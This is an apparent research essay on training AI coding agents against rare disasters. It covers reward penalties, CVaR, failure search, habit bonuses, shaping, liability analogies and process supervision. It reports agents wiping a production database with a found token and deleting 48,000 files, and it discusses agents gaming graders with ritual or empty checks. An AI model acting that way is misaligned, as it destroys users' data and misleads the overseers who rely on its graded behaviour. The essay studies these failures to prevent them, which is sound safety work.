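If hazards appear in 10% of simulated episodes but 0.1% of real ones, each hazardous episode gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and every other episode gets 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. The estimated value of a check is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.0002, the same as without seeding. The variance of the disaster term falls about a hundredfold, so the estimate needs far fewer episodes. The agent still learns to skip the check, because c is 0.01 and the check is worth only 0.0002.

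Frank and colleagues wanted to estimate the value of a fixed way of acting accurately, and their method does this well. In one test, they simulated a telecommunications network between ten North American cities, in which each link failed about once in four years. Their algorithm raised the failure rate during simulation to about once in 54 days and quickly reached a stable estimate of the network's value. The standard method gave noisy estimates and needed much longer runs to reach the same answer.

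The method is most useful together with a larger penalty. With L at 100, the reweighted value of a check is 0.02, and training can estimate it from a manageable number of episodes. But the method requires the true rate of hazards, and nobody has good figures for how often a cleanup script points at live data. Frank and colleagues also assume that rare events happen independently of what the agent does. A connection that someone misconfigured before the agent started fits that assumption, but the access token in the PocketOS case does not, because the agent found it while troubleshooting.

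### Training on the worst episodes

Risk-sensitive methods leave the scores alone and change what training maximises. The most common objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score in the worst share α of episodes. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define it as

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β dβ

where VaR_β is the score that marks off the worst share β of episodes.

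Suppose first that every episode succeeds unless there is a disaster. An agent that never checks has disasters in 0.02% of episodes, so they make up 2% of its worst 1% of episodes. Its CVaR at α = 1% is therefore 0.98, while an agent that always checks scores 0.99. At α = 0.1%, the scores are 0.80 and 0.99. Checking scores higher at any α below 2%, even though a disaster lowers an episode's score by only one point.

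The advantage disappears when ordinary failures are common. If a quarter of episodes fail and score 0, and disasters also score 0, then every episode in the worst 1% scores 0 and CVaR no longer rewards checking. If effort also lowers the score of failed episodes, the lowest scores go to failed attempts that did check.

Learning also stops when the lowest-scoring episodes all have the same score. The usual CVaR update uses only episodes at or below the threshold score and multiplies each one's contribution by its distance from that threshold. If those episodes tie, every distance is zero, so the update is zero. Luo and Delage note that researchers often overlook this problem because they assume continuous rewards, but pass-or-fail tests give the kind of reward that causes it.

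A developer can separate disasters from failures by giving disasters a lower score, say −1. With α at 0.1%, disasters then make up a fifth of the careless agent's tail and lower its CVaR to −0.2. However, only about one episode in a batch of 1,024 contributes to the update. Luo and Delage address this by adding a second term that uses all the sampled episodes, and in their tests, their method learned faster than plain CVaR training.

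Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied these objectives to language models in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained a single model whose users can choose α after training, and it came close to models trained separately for each level of risk. Their objective takes the worst share of responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so it handles rare mistakes on a given prompt better than prompts that are rarely hazardous. In the database example, only one task in a thousand contains a hazard. Even if α is so small that the worst share of responses to a hazardous task contains only disasters, a check adds only 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 to the objective on average, a tenth of what it takes away.

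*RiskPO* (2025) groups answers to several different questions into a bundle and tracks the low end of the bundles' scores. Bundles tie less often than single answers do, but wiping a database would still count no more than a wrong answer unless it was given a lower score.

### Searching for failures

Developers can also search for disasters directly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early example from DeepMind, studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. After about 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing for as long as the training had lasted could easily have missed the problem.

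The researchers trained a second network to predict which starting conditions would lead to failure. The finished agent failed too rarely for the network to learn from, so the researchers used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. When they tested the conditions the network rated most dangerous, they found a humanoid failure after a median of 33 episodes, 3,100 times faster than with random testing. For the car, the speed-up was 198 times.

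Developers can feed such failures back into training as seeded hazards, without having to design them. The method assumes that a strong agent's failures resemble its earlier ones. It also searches only conditions the simulator can produce, so it would never find a misdirected connection in an environment with no live data.

Uesato and colleagues searched for dangerous situations. Zhao and colleagues search for dangerous responses to a given prompt. Their method, RePULSe, which worked best in the two-token experiment, trains a second model alongside the main one to produce outputs that score badly but that the main model might still plausibly write. If p(s) is the main model's probability of output s and r(s) is its reward, the second model aims for probabilities proportional to

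p(s) e^(−βr(s))

A larger β shifts the second model further towards bad outputs. Training then rewards the main model as usual and directly lowers the probability of the bad outputs the second model produced.

The score given to disasters matters here too. An agent that works beside live data might wipe it in one attempt in 5,000 and fail in ordinary ways a quarter of the time. With β = 0.2 and disasters scored at −50, disasters would make up about 84% of the second model's target. If they were scored at 0, like other failures, they would make up only about 0.02%.

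Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe on chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke bad answers. They counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. Because the second model roughly doubles the computation, they gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad outputs, although for the smaller model this held only where bad outputs were already rare. In a small test of ten prompts, RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimised prompts.

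The responses were at most 100 tokens long, far shorter than an agent's session. RePULSe's advantage also depended on the main model having almost finished learning. When the model still had much to learn, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that had twice as many updates. The researchers expect the search to be harder with better-trained models, because these produce few bad outputs for the second model to learn from.

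Work in 2026 has made progress on that last problem, mostly by measuring rare failures rather than training models to avoid them. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model's parameters until the event becomes common, then use importance sampling to estimate its original probability. The copy learns from a smooth substitute signal, so the method can start without examples of the event. They tested it on more than 300 events in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

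Yang and colleagues cite a deleted production database as a reason for their work, but they tested their method on short texts whose true probabilities they could establish independently. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model rather than an altered one, and shifts sampling effort towards unfinished outputs that seem to be leading to the rare event. A developer could use either method to estimate how often a known kind of error occurs, and could use the examples it finds as training material.

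### Hazards that nobody anticipated

Most of these remedies work only if someone knows about the hazard, builds it or finds it in advance. A penalty for wiping live data applies only if the grader inspects the live data. Yang and colleagues can estimate the probability of almost any event, but only after someone has written a test to detect it. CVaR training doesn't require a list of hazards, but the agent can learn only from disasters that occur in training and receive low scores.

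Training an agent on planted hazards may not prepare it for hazards its developers didn't think of. In September 2026, for example, an agent reportedly deleted 48,000 files by following Windows junctions, which are links between folders. Developers who had thought of this hazard could have planted some junctions in a few hours. If they had planted only misdirected database connections, the agent would have learned to check connections, but perhaps nothing about folders.

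Outcome training may still work with an incomplete list of hazards if the habit of checking spreads from planted hazards to others. The mixed results of the puzzle experiment suggest that developers can't assume it will, but they can measure whether it does. For example, they could train an agent on misdirected connections and shared drives, then count how often it checks a folder that contains a junction.

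## How rewarding careful habits on every episode changes the incentive

A developer who can count how often an agent checks a folder before deleting it can also include that count in the reward. The agent's score then depends on its behavior in every episode that includes a deletion, even when there is no hazard.

### A bonus for checking

Suppose that in the database example the grader adds a bonus b whenever the agent checks its target before deleting. The expected score becomes

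V = 1 + q(b − c) − (1 − q)hdL

and the push towards checking becomes

dV/dq = b − c + hdL

With c at 0.01 and hdL at 0.0002, the push is positive once b exceeds 0.0098. A bonus of 0.02 gives a push of +0.0102, compared with −0.0098 from the outcome reward alone. If checking carries no penalty, the bonus adds 100 times as much to the push as the avoided disasters do. A disaster lowers the reward by a full point, 50 times the bonus, but only one unchecked episode in 5,000 ends in disaster. The bonus can be earned in every episode.

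A penalty of 100 for disasters, or hazards planted in a tenth of episodes, would also make a check worth 0.02 on average, but the score would reflect this only when a disaster occurred. The bonus applies every time the agent checks, so its effect is much easier to detect among ordinary failures. If checking doesn't itself lower the score and a quarter of episodes fail for unrelated reasons, the gap in average score reaches twice its standard error after about 3,700 episodes with the check and as many without. With the outcome reward alone, this takes nearly 40 million of each.

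The bonus also changes group-relative training. In the earlier group of eight successful attempts, the four careful ones scored 0.99, which was below the average. With the bonus they score 1.01, which is 0.005 above the new average. If the method divides by the group's standard deviation, that 0.005 becomes +1, so any bonus clearly larger than c has about the same effect in such groups. Before the bonus was added, this division magnified the penalty for effort. It now magnifies the reward for care, and it would do the same if the bonus rewarded a pointless precaution.

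The training signal still weakens as the habit improves, but the habit improves faster. If checking carries no penalty, a bonus of 0.02 makes each tenfold reduction in skipped checks about 100 times faster, so a reduction that would have taken a hundred million episodes takes about a million.

The bonus also makes an agent more likely to keep the habit if it already has it. In the earlier example with a penalty for drifting from the original model, an agent that began by checking 95% of the time ended at 88% with β = 0.01 and at 0.1% with β = 0.001. With the bonus, it ends at 98% when β = 0.01 and skips about one check in 500,000 when β = 0.001.

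A developer can use a habit bonus without foreseeing each hazard. If the agent earns the bonus by listing what a command will delete, the list may reveal a misdirected connection, a shared drive or a folder of customer files, even if none of these appeared in training. The training environment also doesn't need a realistic live database, because the grader scores only the agent's actions.

Outcome rewards still have one important advantage, which is that they reinforce a precaution only as far as it works and can reinforce precautions that nobody thought to list. Let e be the protective effect, the share of disasters that the habit prevents when the agent performs it. The push is then b − c + ehdL. If the check is useless, e is zero and the outcome term disappears, but the bonus remains, so training teaches the useless check almost as firmly as a good one. A developer who uses a habit bonus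 therefore has to find out separately whether the habit works.

### Why the bonus has to change the objective

Researchers have long used reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide agents towards distant goals, and it has often gone wrong. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

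Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which extra rewards avoid this problem. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to a step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If potential rises towards the goal, a rider gains potential by approaching the goal and loses it by turning back, so riding in a full circle earns nothing overall when γ = 1.

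This kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the ranking of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the developer can assume more about the environment.

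This guarantee is a problem for the database agent. Suppose the potential is 0 before the agent checks its target and 0.02 afterward. With γ = 1, checking immediately adds 0.02 to the agent's score. But the potential must return to zero when the episode ends, or it would bias the total, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent then loses the 0.02, so checking still lowers its expected score by 0.0098.

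In group-relative training that scores whole episodes, shaping of this kind has no effect. The extra rewards in an episode add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so subtracting the group's average cancels this term.

Shaping does affect methods that learn step by step, but only by giving them a head start. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial action-value estimates include the potential. A head start towards checking could help if the developer had already made checking worthwhile, for example by planting hazards. If the objective favors skipping checks, further training will still lead the agent to skip them. Müller and Kudenko similarly argue that in tasks with a goal, the incentive to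 finish at the goal has to come from the original reward.

A useful habit bonus therefore has to change which policy is best, so it loses the guarantee. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the original score reflected what the user wanted. On the earlier scale, where a failed task takes one hour of the user's time and a wiped database takes 10,000, a check with a protective effect of 0.9 saves 1.8 hours on average. The same check is worth about 0.0002 under the pass-or-fail score, so a bonus of 0.02 is a modest correction in the right direction. For an agent that will only work in disposable sandboxes, the same bonus rewards wasted effort.

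### Habits that a grader can see

A habit is suitable for grading if it leaves evidence in ordinary episodes and plausibly prevents serious harm. Six habits are candidates for agents that work with files, databases and cloud services.

| Habit | Evidence in the record of actions | Hazard it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the target | The agent displays the account, server or full path before a destructive command | The command would reach a live system |
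| Do a dry run | The agent previews what a command would change | A pattern or link covers more files than expected |
| Make a backup | The agent copies the data to a separate place and confirms that the copy exists | The change turns out to be wrong |
| Narrow the scope | The agent names particular files and uses limited credentials | Valuable data sits next to the target |
| Ask before irreversible steps | The agent describes the step and waits for an answer | The agent has misread what the user wants |
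| Stop on surprise | The agent makes no further changes until it has investigated an unexpected result | The agent is wrong about how the system is set up |

How much a habit protects depends on how it is carried out. At PocketOS the backups reportedly disappeared along with the database, so a copy in the same place would not have helped. A copy out of the agent's reach, like the Dropbox versions of William Baude's law notes, is safer. In the reported deletion of 48,000 files, a dry run might have shown an implausibly long list of files, but only if the preview followed the Windows junctions as the delete command did.

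A short script can often recognise a preview or a backup, but a model judge or a person has to decide whether a question was worth asking or whether a result should have surprised the agent. Many episodes contain no surprises, so the habit of stopping when surprised shows up less often in everyday work. A developer who wants to train it will probably have to plant some harmless surprises, such as an unexpected file owner or a folder far larger than its description suggests.

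### How to pay for them

If the agent must make exactly one deletion, a 0.02 bonus for checking first and a 0.02 penalty for not checking have the same effect, because training compares scores with a baseline. The two schemes differ when the agent can choose how many deletions to make. With the bonus, each checked deletion earns 0.01 after a 0.01 deduction for effort, so splitting a cleanup into 50 deletions earns 0.5, half the reward for finishing the task. With the penalty, a checked deletion still loses 0.01 for effort, so the agent has a reason to delete less. That is usually safer, although a large penalty could teach it to leave necessary work undone.

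*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewards an agent's overall workflow, partly with a model judge, and adds a score of −1 or 0 for each tool call. The researchers worried that agents would get higher scores from the judge through "ritualistic behaviors", such as rerunning the same test command to satisfy a criterion that requires repeated attempts at a fix. Their programmed checks therefore penalise consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. Because these scores are never positive, an agent can't accumulate them to outweigh its other rewards.

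A developer must also decide whether to score individual steps or whole episodes. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe outcome rewards as a single coarse signal for a long chain of reasoning, and say that feedback on steps or whole records makes it easier to assign credit. A bonus for the whole episode reinforces every action in it, while a bonus attached to the check reinforces that action directly.

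But step-by-step bonuses are easier to exploit. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball, which may get more reward from touching it than from scoring. An agent rewarded for each check could inspect the same folder repeatedly. The grader can prevent this by counting at most one check per destructive step and basing the reward on the share of those steps that the agent checked. An agent that checks all 50 of its deletions then gets no more reward than one that checks its only deletion.

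If the bonus is proportional to the share of deletions the agent checks, one unchecked deletion in 50 lowers a 0.02 bonus by only 0.0004, yet it can still destroy the database. Giving the bonus only if the agent checks every deletion matches the danger better. But an agent that checks half the time would earn it in only about one in a thousand episodes with ten deletions, if its choices were independent. It might therefore work to start with the proportional bonus and switch to the stricter rule once checking is common.

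The remaining choice is whether to give the bonus when the task fails. Giving it only on success prevents an agent from earning reward by looking careful without making progress. But if a quarter of tasks fail for unrelated reasons, this rule reduces the average value of a 0.02 bonus to 0.015. The agent also gets no bonus when it checks, finds live data and correctly hands the task back, which is when the check mattered most.

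*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes the same problem in interactive games where an agent should gather evidence before answering. Outcome rewards penalise a careful search whenever the agent loses. The tested base models gave 64% to 97% of their answers before they had enough evidence. According to the paper, a model judge that sees the correct answer may also reward a lucky guess and mark down a belief that is correct but still uncertain. It therefore seems best to reward careful habits regardless of the result, and to hide the result from the judge. A reward of 0.02 for careful habits, against a full point for success, gives the agent little incentive to be careful instead of finishing the task.

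Rewarding an agent for checking does not teach it to act on what it finds. An agent that finds a live database and deletes it anyway still earns the reward for checking. Stopping needs a separate reward, as it does under outcome rewards, and the grader should give it only when there was a reason to stop.

### From checks to fewer disasters

In N episodes, the expected number of disasters is

N × hd × (1 − qe)

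With no checks, a million episodes contain 200 disasters. The table shows how many remain at different checking rates and protective effects.

| Checking rate | Protective effect 0.5 | Protective effect 0.9 | Protective effect 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 38 | 22 |
| 99% | 101 | 22 | 4 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 2 |

With a checking rate of 99% and a protective effect of 0.9, about 22 disasters remain. Two come from skipped checks, and the other 20 happen even though the agent checked, perhaps because a test system and a live one had nearly identical names. Training the habit further could prevent at most two more disasters, while a check with a protective effect of 0.99 would prevent about 18. Once a habit is well established, developers should probably focus on improving the check.

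Developers can measure a check's protective effect by planting hazards in test episodes. Suppose an agent causes 200 disasters in 1,000 of these episodes when it skips the check, and 20 in another 1,000 when it performs it. The protective effect is then 1 − 20/200 = 0.9. The test has to assign the check at random or require it in half the episodes. Otherwise the agent may check mainly in easy cases, which would make the habit look better than it is. Outcome measurements can therefore show which habits are worth rewarding, even if the training reward comes mostly from conduct.

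The calculation also assumes that the agent learned a real check, which requires a grader that can recognize one. Suppose the grader credits a share t of real checks and mistakenly credits a share f of episodes without one. Checking then raises the average bonus by b(t − f). With b at 0.02 and c at 0.01, t has to exceed f by more than 0.49 for training to favor checking. Agents may also learn checks that satisfy the grader but reveal nothing.

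Finally, the agent has to keep the habit when a real hazard appears. The q in the formula is the checking rate in hazardous episodes, which may differ from the overall rate. Hazards may turn up in long sessions, with unfamiliar tools or when a user is in a hurry, and an agent might be less careful in those conditions. If it checked 99% of the time in ordinary episodes but only 50% of the time in hazardous ones, a million episodes would contain about 110 disasters. Its overall checking rate would still be 98.95%, so its records would look excellent. Developers therefore need to measure the habit separately in hazardous conditions that the agent did not meet in training.

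### Liability and regulation

In law, liability rules work like outcome rewards, making people pay for the harm they cause, while safety regulations work like process rewards, requiring precautions whether or not harm follows. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) compares the two by asking who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue them, and how much each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits typical accidents, but that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct controls.

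The database example is closest to the problem of injurers who cannot pay in full, whom Shavell calls "judgment proof" in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a factory could spend $50,000 to halve a 2% chance of an accident that would do $100 million of damage. The precaution would save society $1 million on average. But a company with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save it just $10,000 on average, and liability gives it no reason to spend the $50,000.

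*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) sets out the general case. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, H the harm, A the injurer's assets, and σ the chance of a lawsuit after an accident. (Shavell uses different letters.) Society wants the injurer to minimise x + p(x)H, but under liability the injurer minimises

x + p(x) × σ × min(H, A)

The company takes too little care whenever A is less than H or a lawsuit is uncertain. An agent with a pass-or-fail score is in much the same position. It can do 10,000 hours of damage and lose only one point, and if the tests never inspect the live database, σ is zero. Raising L is like requiring the company to hold more assets.

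Regulation avoids this limit, but Shavell's regulator doesn't know how much harm each party could do, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The safest parties then take more care than they should, and the most dangerous take too little. A grader that requires the same check before every deletion has the same weakness. The agent wastes effort checking scratch files and may check too little before deleting something near customer records.

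In Shavell's model, it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. Liability leads the more dangerous parties to exceed the required standard, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would under regulation alone. But if injurers' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability doesn't make them take more care. The same appears to be true of wiped databases, since a check is worth only one-fiftieth of its cost under the pass-or-fail score. Everyday coding errors do reduce the score, so outcome rewards already provide a reason to avoid them.

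These results are theoretical, and the basic model assumes conditions more favorable to liability than those in training usually are. It assumes that injurers know how much harm they could do and weigh it correctly, while an agent learns only from the accidents that occur in training. Shavell also considers parties who underestimate the risk. They take even less care under liability, and a better-informed regulator can correct for their mistake. A developer is in the same position as that regulator when it knows about database accidents that its agent has never encountered.

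### Small accidents and large ones

Requiring precautions helps only if they address the right danger. Workplace safety specialists have argued about this since 1931, when H. W. Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Because he thought small and large accidents mostly had the same causes, he advised employers to look for clues in the small ones. If something similar held for AI agents, training away everyday mistakes would also prevent disasters.

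Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, rejects the idea. Nobody has found Heinrich's original data, and he changed his account of the ratio without explanation. The first edition of Heinrich's book said the 330 accidents all had the same cause, the second that they were of the same kind, and the third that they also involved the same person. Manuele points out that a worker who falls from the tenth floor does not have a ten-in-eleven chance of escaping unhurt. Heinrich also counted almost any injury that needed more than first aid as "major", so his ratio does not estimate deaths.

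Manuele also cites US insurance figures showing that, between 1999 and 2003, claims under $2,000 fell about three times as much as claims worth $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as those above $50,000. Severe injuries did become less frequent, but a company that looked only at total claims would have overestimated how much they had declined.

A later study of mines gives some support to each side. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether one year's incidents predicted a death in the next. Each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each reportable event without an injury multiplied them by 1.08. Much of this effect was due to mine size, because mines with more working hours have more incidents of every kind. After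 controlling for hours and for the other types of incident, the figures fell to 1.37 and 1.02, and less severe injuries no longer predicted deaths.

The events without injuries included roof falls, fires and explosions of gas or dust, which could easily have killed someone. This may explain why they kept some predictive value when ordinary injuries did not, although the study didn't test this. Manuele similarly allows that frequent accidents may warn of severe ones when they involve a powerful source of energy, such as heavy vehicles or electricity. For an agent, deleting something without checking it first is more like these events than misspelling a variable or leaving a file untidy. The evidence favors rewarding care around destructive actions over general neatness.

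Manuele's larger objection is that employers concentrate on workers' behaviour when they should redesign the work. He describes a plant where a toxic gas alarm had been deteriorating for years. Managers declined to replace it and cut the maintenance staff by a third. They required workers to test for gas before entering the area, but supervisors let people skip the test. Eventually the alarm failed, a worker went in without testing, and the gas killed him. A grader could reward a careful habit like testing for gas, but a working alarm would have protected even a worker who skipped the test.

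The same objection applies to agents. However well the agent had been trained, PocketOS would have been safer if it had never had access to a token that could delete live data. Restricted permissions and separate backups should come first where they are possible. Careful habits matter most where these protections are missing, because the company that trains an agent usually doesn't control the systems its customers connect it to.

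### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, examined safety management at all five of the company's American refineries. It distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and other failures that can cause explosions. ("Process" here means the industrial process, so the term has no direct connection with process rewards.)

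BP had considerably improved its personal safety record and took falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel found that this created a "false sense of confidence". It found that all five refineries sometimes tolerated serious departures from safe operating practice, and it reported overdue equipment inspections and tests. It also warned that a long period without a major accident doesn't show that process safety is adequate, since people may come to accept such departures as normal.

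The panel recommended that BP track both lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, and leading indicators, which measure whether precautions are in place before an accident. For a coding agent, the test pass rate and the number of deleted databases are lagging indicators, while the share of deletions with a proper check is a leading one. A high pass rate can mislead in the same way as a low injury rate, because it mostly measures failures other than catastrophic ones.

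The case doesn't prove that better indicators would have prevented the explosion, because the panel assessed safety management and did not investigate the causes of the accident. It also found that BP already tracked some relevant figures but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. The company's safety audits concentrated on whether legally required management systems were in place and did not appear to check whether those systems were delivering the safety BP wanted. A developer that rewards backups could make the same mistake by counting backup commands without trying to restore the data.

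## What comparisons of process and outcome supervision found in reasoning tasks

Most direct comparisons of process and outcome rewards use mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers and people can grade the solutions line by line. Researchers usually call the two approaches process supervision and outcome supervision. "Supervision" is broader than "reward" because labels on steps or answers can also train a separate model that picks the best of several solutions.

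### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first comprehensive comparison on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human graders found at least one wrong step. In one such case, a model asked how many face masks a man uses in two days reached the right answer, 12, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

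The most outcome-based method gave a model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. The most process-based method trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, the researchers again generated 96 solutions per problem, then chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | How they chose the answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
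|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
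| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Process and outcome supervision led to similar final-answer error rates. Outcome supervision needed only one to four tokens of labels per problem, while process supervision needed hundreds. But on problems they answered correctly, the models trained only on final answers reasoned much worse, so checking only final answers would have missed most of the difference between the two methods.

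The paper's best-known figure, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, is easy to misread as the effect of process supervision. The 14.0% belongs to the previous best system, a larger model from another team that had only seen examples in its prompt. The 3.4% belongs to a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained against an outcome reward model. Its process-trained counterpart scored 3.8%, and the graders disagreed so often that the study can't separate the two. (Counting only the errors that both graders marked gives 0.0% and 0.5%. Counting those that either marked gives 6.8% and 7.1%.)

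A reward model trained only on final answers improved the reasoning by a surprising amount. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier to learn than working out the answer. Training on final answers can teach a model to recognise wrong steps in mathematics because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. They expected process and outcome to agree less closely in other fields. The database example is an extreme case, since an unchecked deletion spoils the result only once in 5,000 episodes. Those results would give a reward model almost no evidence that the missing check matters.

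Their experiments with abstaining are also relevant to agents that should sometimes hand a task back. When the researchers let the process-trained system decline the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, final-answer error on the rest fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. For the model trained only on right answers, error fell about threefold. The researchers suggest that sound steps give the reward model better evidence about when to trust an answer, but they did not test this.

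### The 2022 case for supervising process

Seven months before that paper appeared, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision in a 2022 essay for the research organisation Ought. One of their examples is an AI system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train it on returns, which would teach it to choose actions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to choose actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has AI tools for examining each proposal thoroughly.

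They gave two reasons to prefer foresight. In the near term, it lets people use AI for work whose results arrive late or never, such as long-range forecasting and policy advice. In the long term, it gives a system less opportunity to cause a catastrophe by gaming the measure of its results. Uesato and colleagues make the second argument more precise. If training rewards an assistant for its users' total satisfaction, the assistant can gain by shifting their preferences towards things that are easy to provide. Such a shift may still happen when training rewards each action on its own merits, but it adds nothing to the reward for the earlier actions that caused it.

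*Thoughts on process based supervision*, a later discussion of the idea, gives its newer name as MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximise approval for its current step, while the approver considers the step's later consequences.

Rewarding a careful habit is a modest version of the same proposal. A supervisor who sees an agent about to delete a database without checking which one it is connected to can object immediately, and the objection is just as valid in the 4,999 cases out of 5,000 where nothing breaks.

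Process supervision requires a supervisor who knows what good work looks like. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts, which an AI system can improve using measured power consumption and area. Grading each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge, and might rule out good designs that experts don't understand. As a rule of thumb, they suggest supervising outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process elsewhere. Tests of a coding agent's program may be quite reliable but still incomplete if they don't check the live database.

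### Choosing among many solutions

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) did the most to popularise process supervision. The researchers used a model based on GPT-4 to write solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. People marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. The training data contained about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution.

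"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested a process reward model by using it to pick the best of up to 1,860 generated solutions to each of 500 test problems. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, well above the results for an outcome reward model and majority voting. On newer exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, which the models could not have seen, the process reward model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for voting.

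The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. The models trained on process labels did better at every amount of data. They think the DeepMind study found so little difference in accuracy because it used far fewer step labels on easier problems.

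This study tested only selection. The researchers deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so its habits did not change. Selection could still help an agent that proposes several plans before it runs one. If half of its plans include a check, a set of eight has a 99.6% chance of containing at least one that does, and a good reward model can pick it. If only one plan in a hundred includes a check, the chance is 7.7%. A habit that is nearly absent therefore has to come from training. Training also requires a more robust reward model, because the agent keeps adapting to whatever scores well.

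OpenAI's method of choosing which solutions to label would need to change for agents. OpenAI mainly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current reward model rated highly even though the answer was wrong. It estimates that this kind of selection made labelling 2.6 times as efficient. Only 13% of the solutions labelled in the main phase ended in a right answer. A developer who chose database episodes this way would almost never show labellers a careless deletion that happened to end well, even though those are the episodes that need the labels.

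Whether graders catch an unchecked deletion also depends on their instructions. DeepMind's graders looked for the first step that contained incorrect information or had to be undone to reach the right solution. An unchecked deletion in an ordinary episode does neither, so a grader following this rule would accept it. OpenAI's labellers could also reject a step as unreasonable, which might cover a missing check, but naming the check in the instructions would be safer.

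### Step labels computed from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for ways to compute them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, judged a step by how often a model could finish the problem correctly from there. They took a partial solution, had a second model complete it N times, and compared the answers a₁, …, a_N with the right answer a*. The "soft" label for the step is the share of completions that succeed:

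y = (1/N) × (number of completions with aⱼ = a*)

A step's "hard" label is 1 if at least one of N completions from that step succeeds, and 0 otherwise. With N set to eight, this method labelled every step in about 440,000 solutions without human readers.

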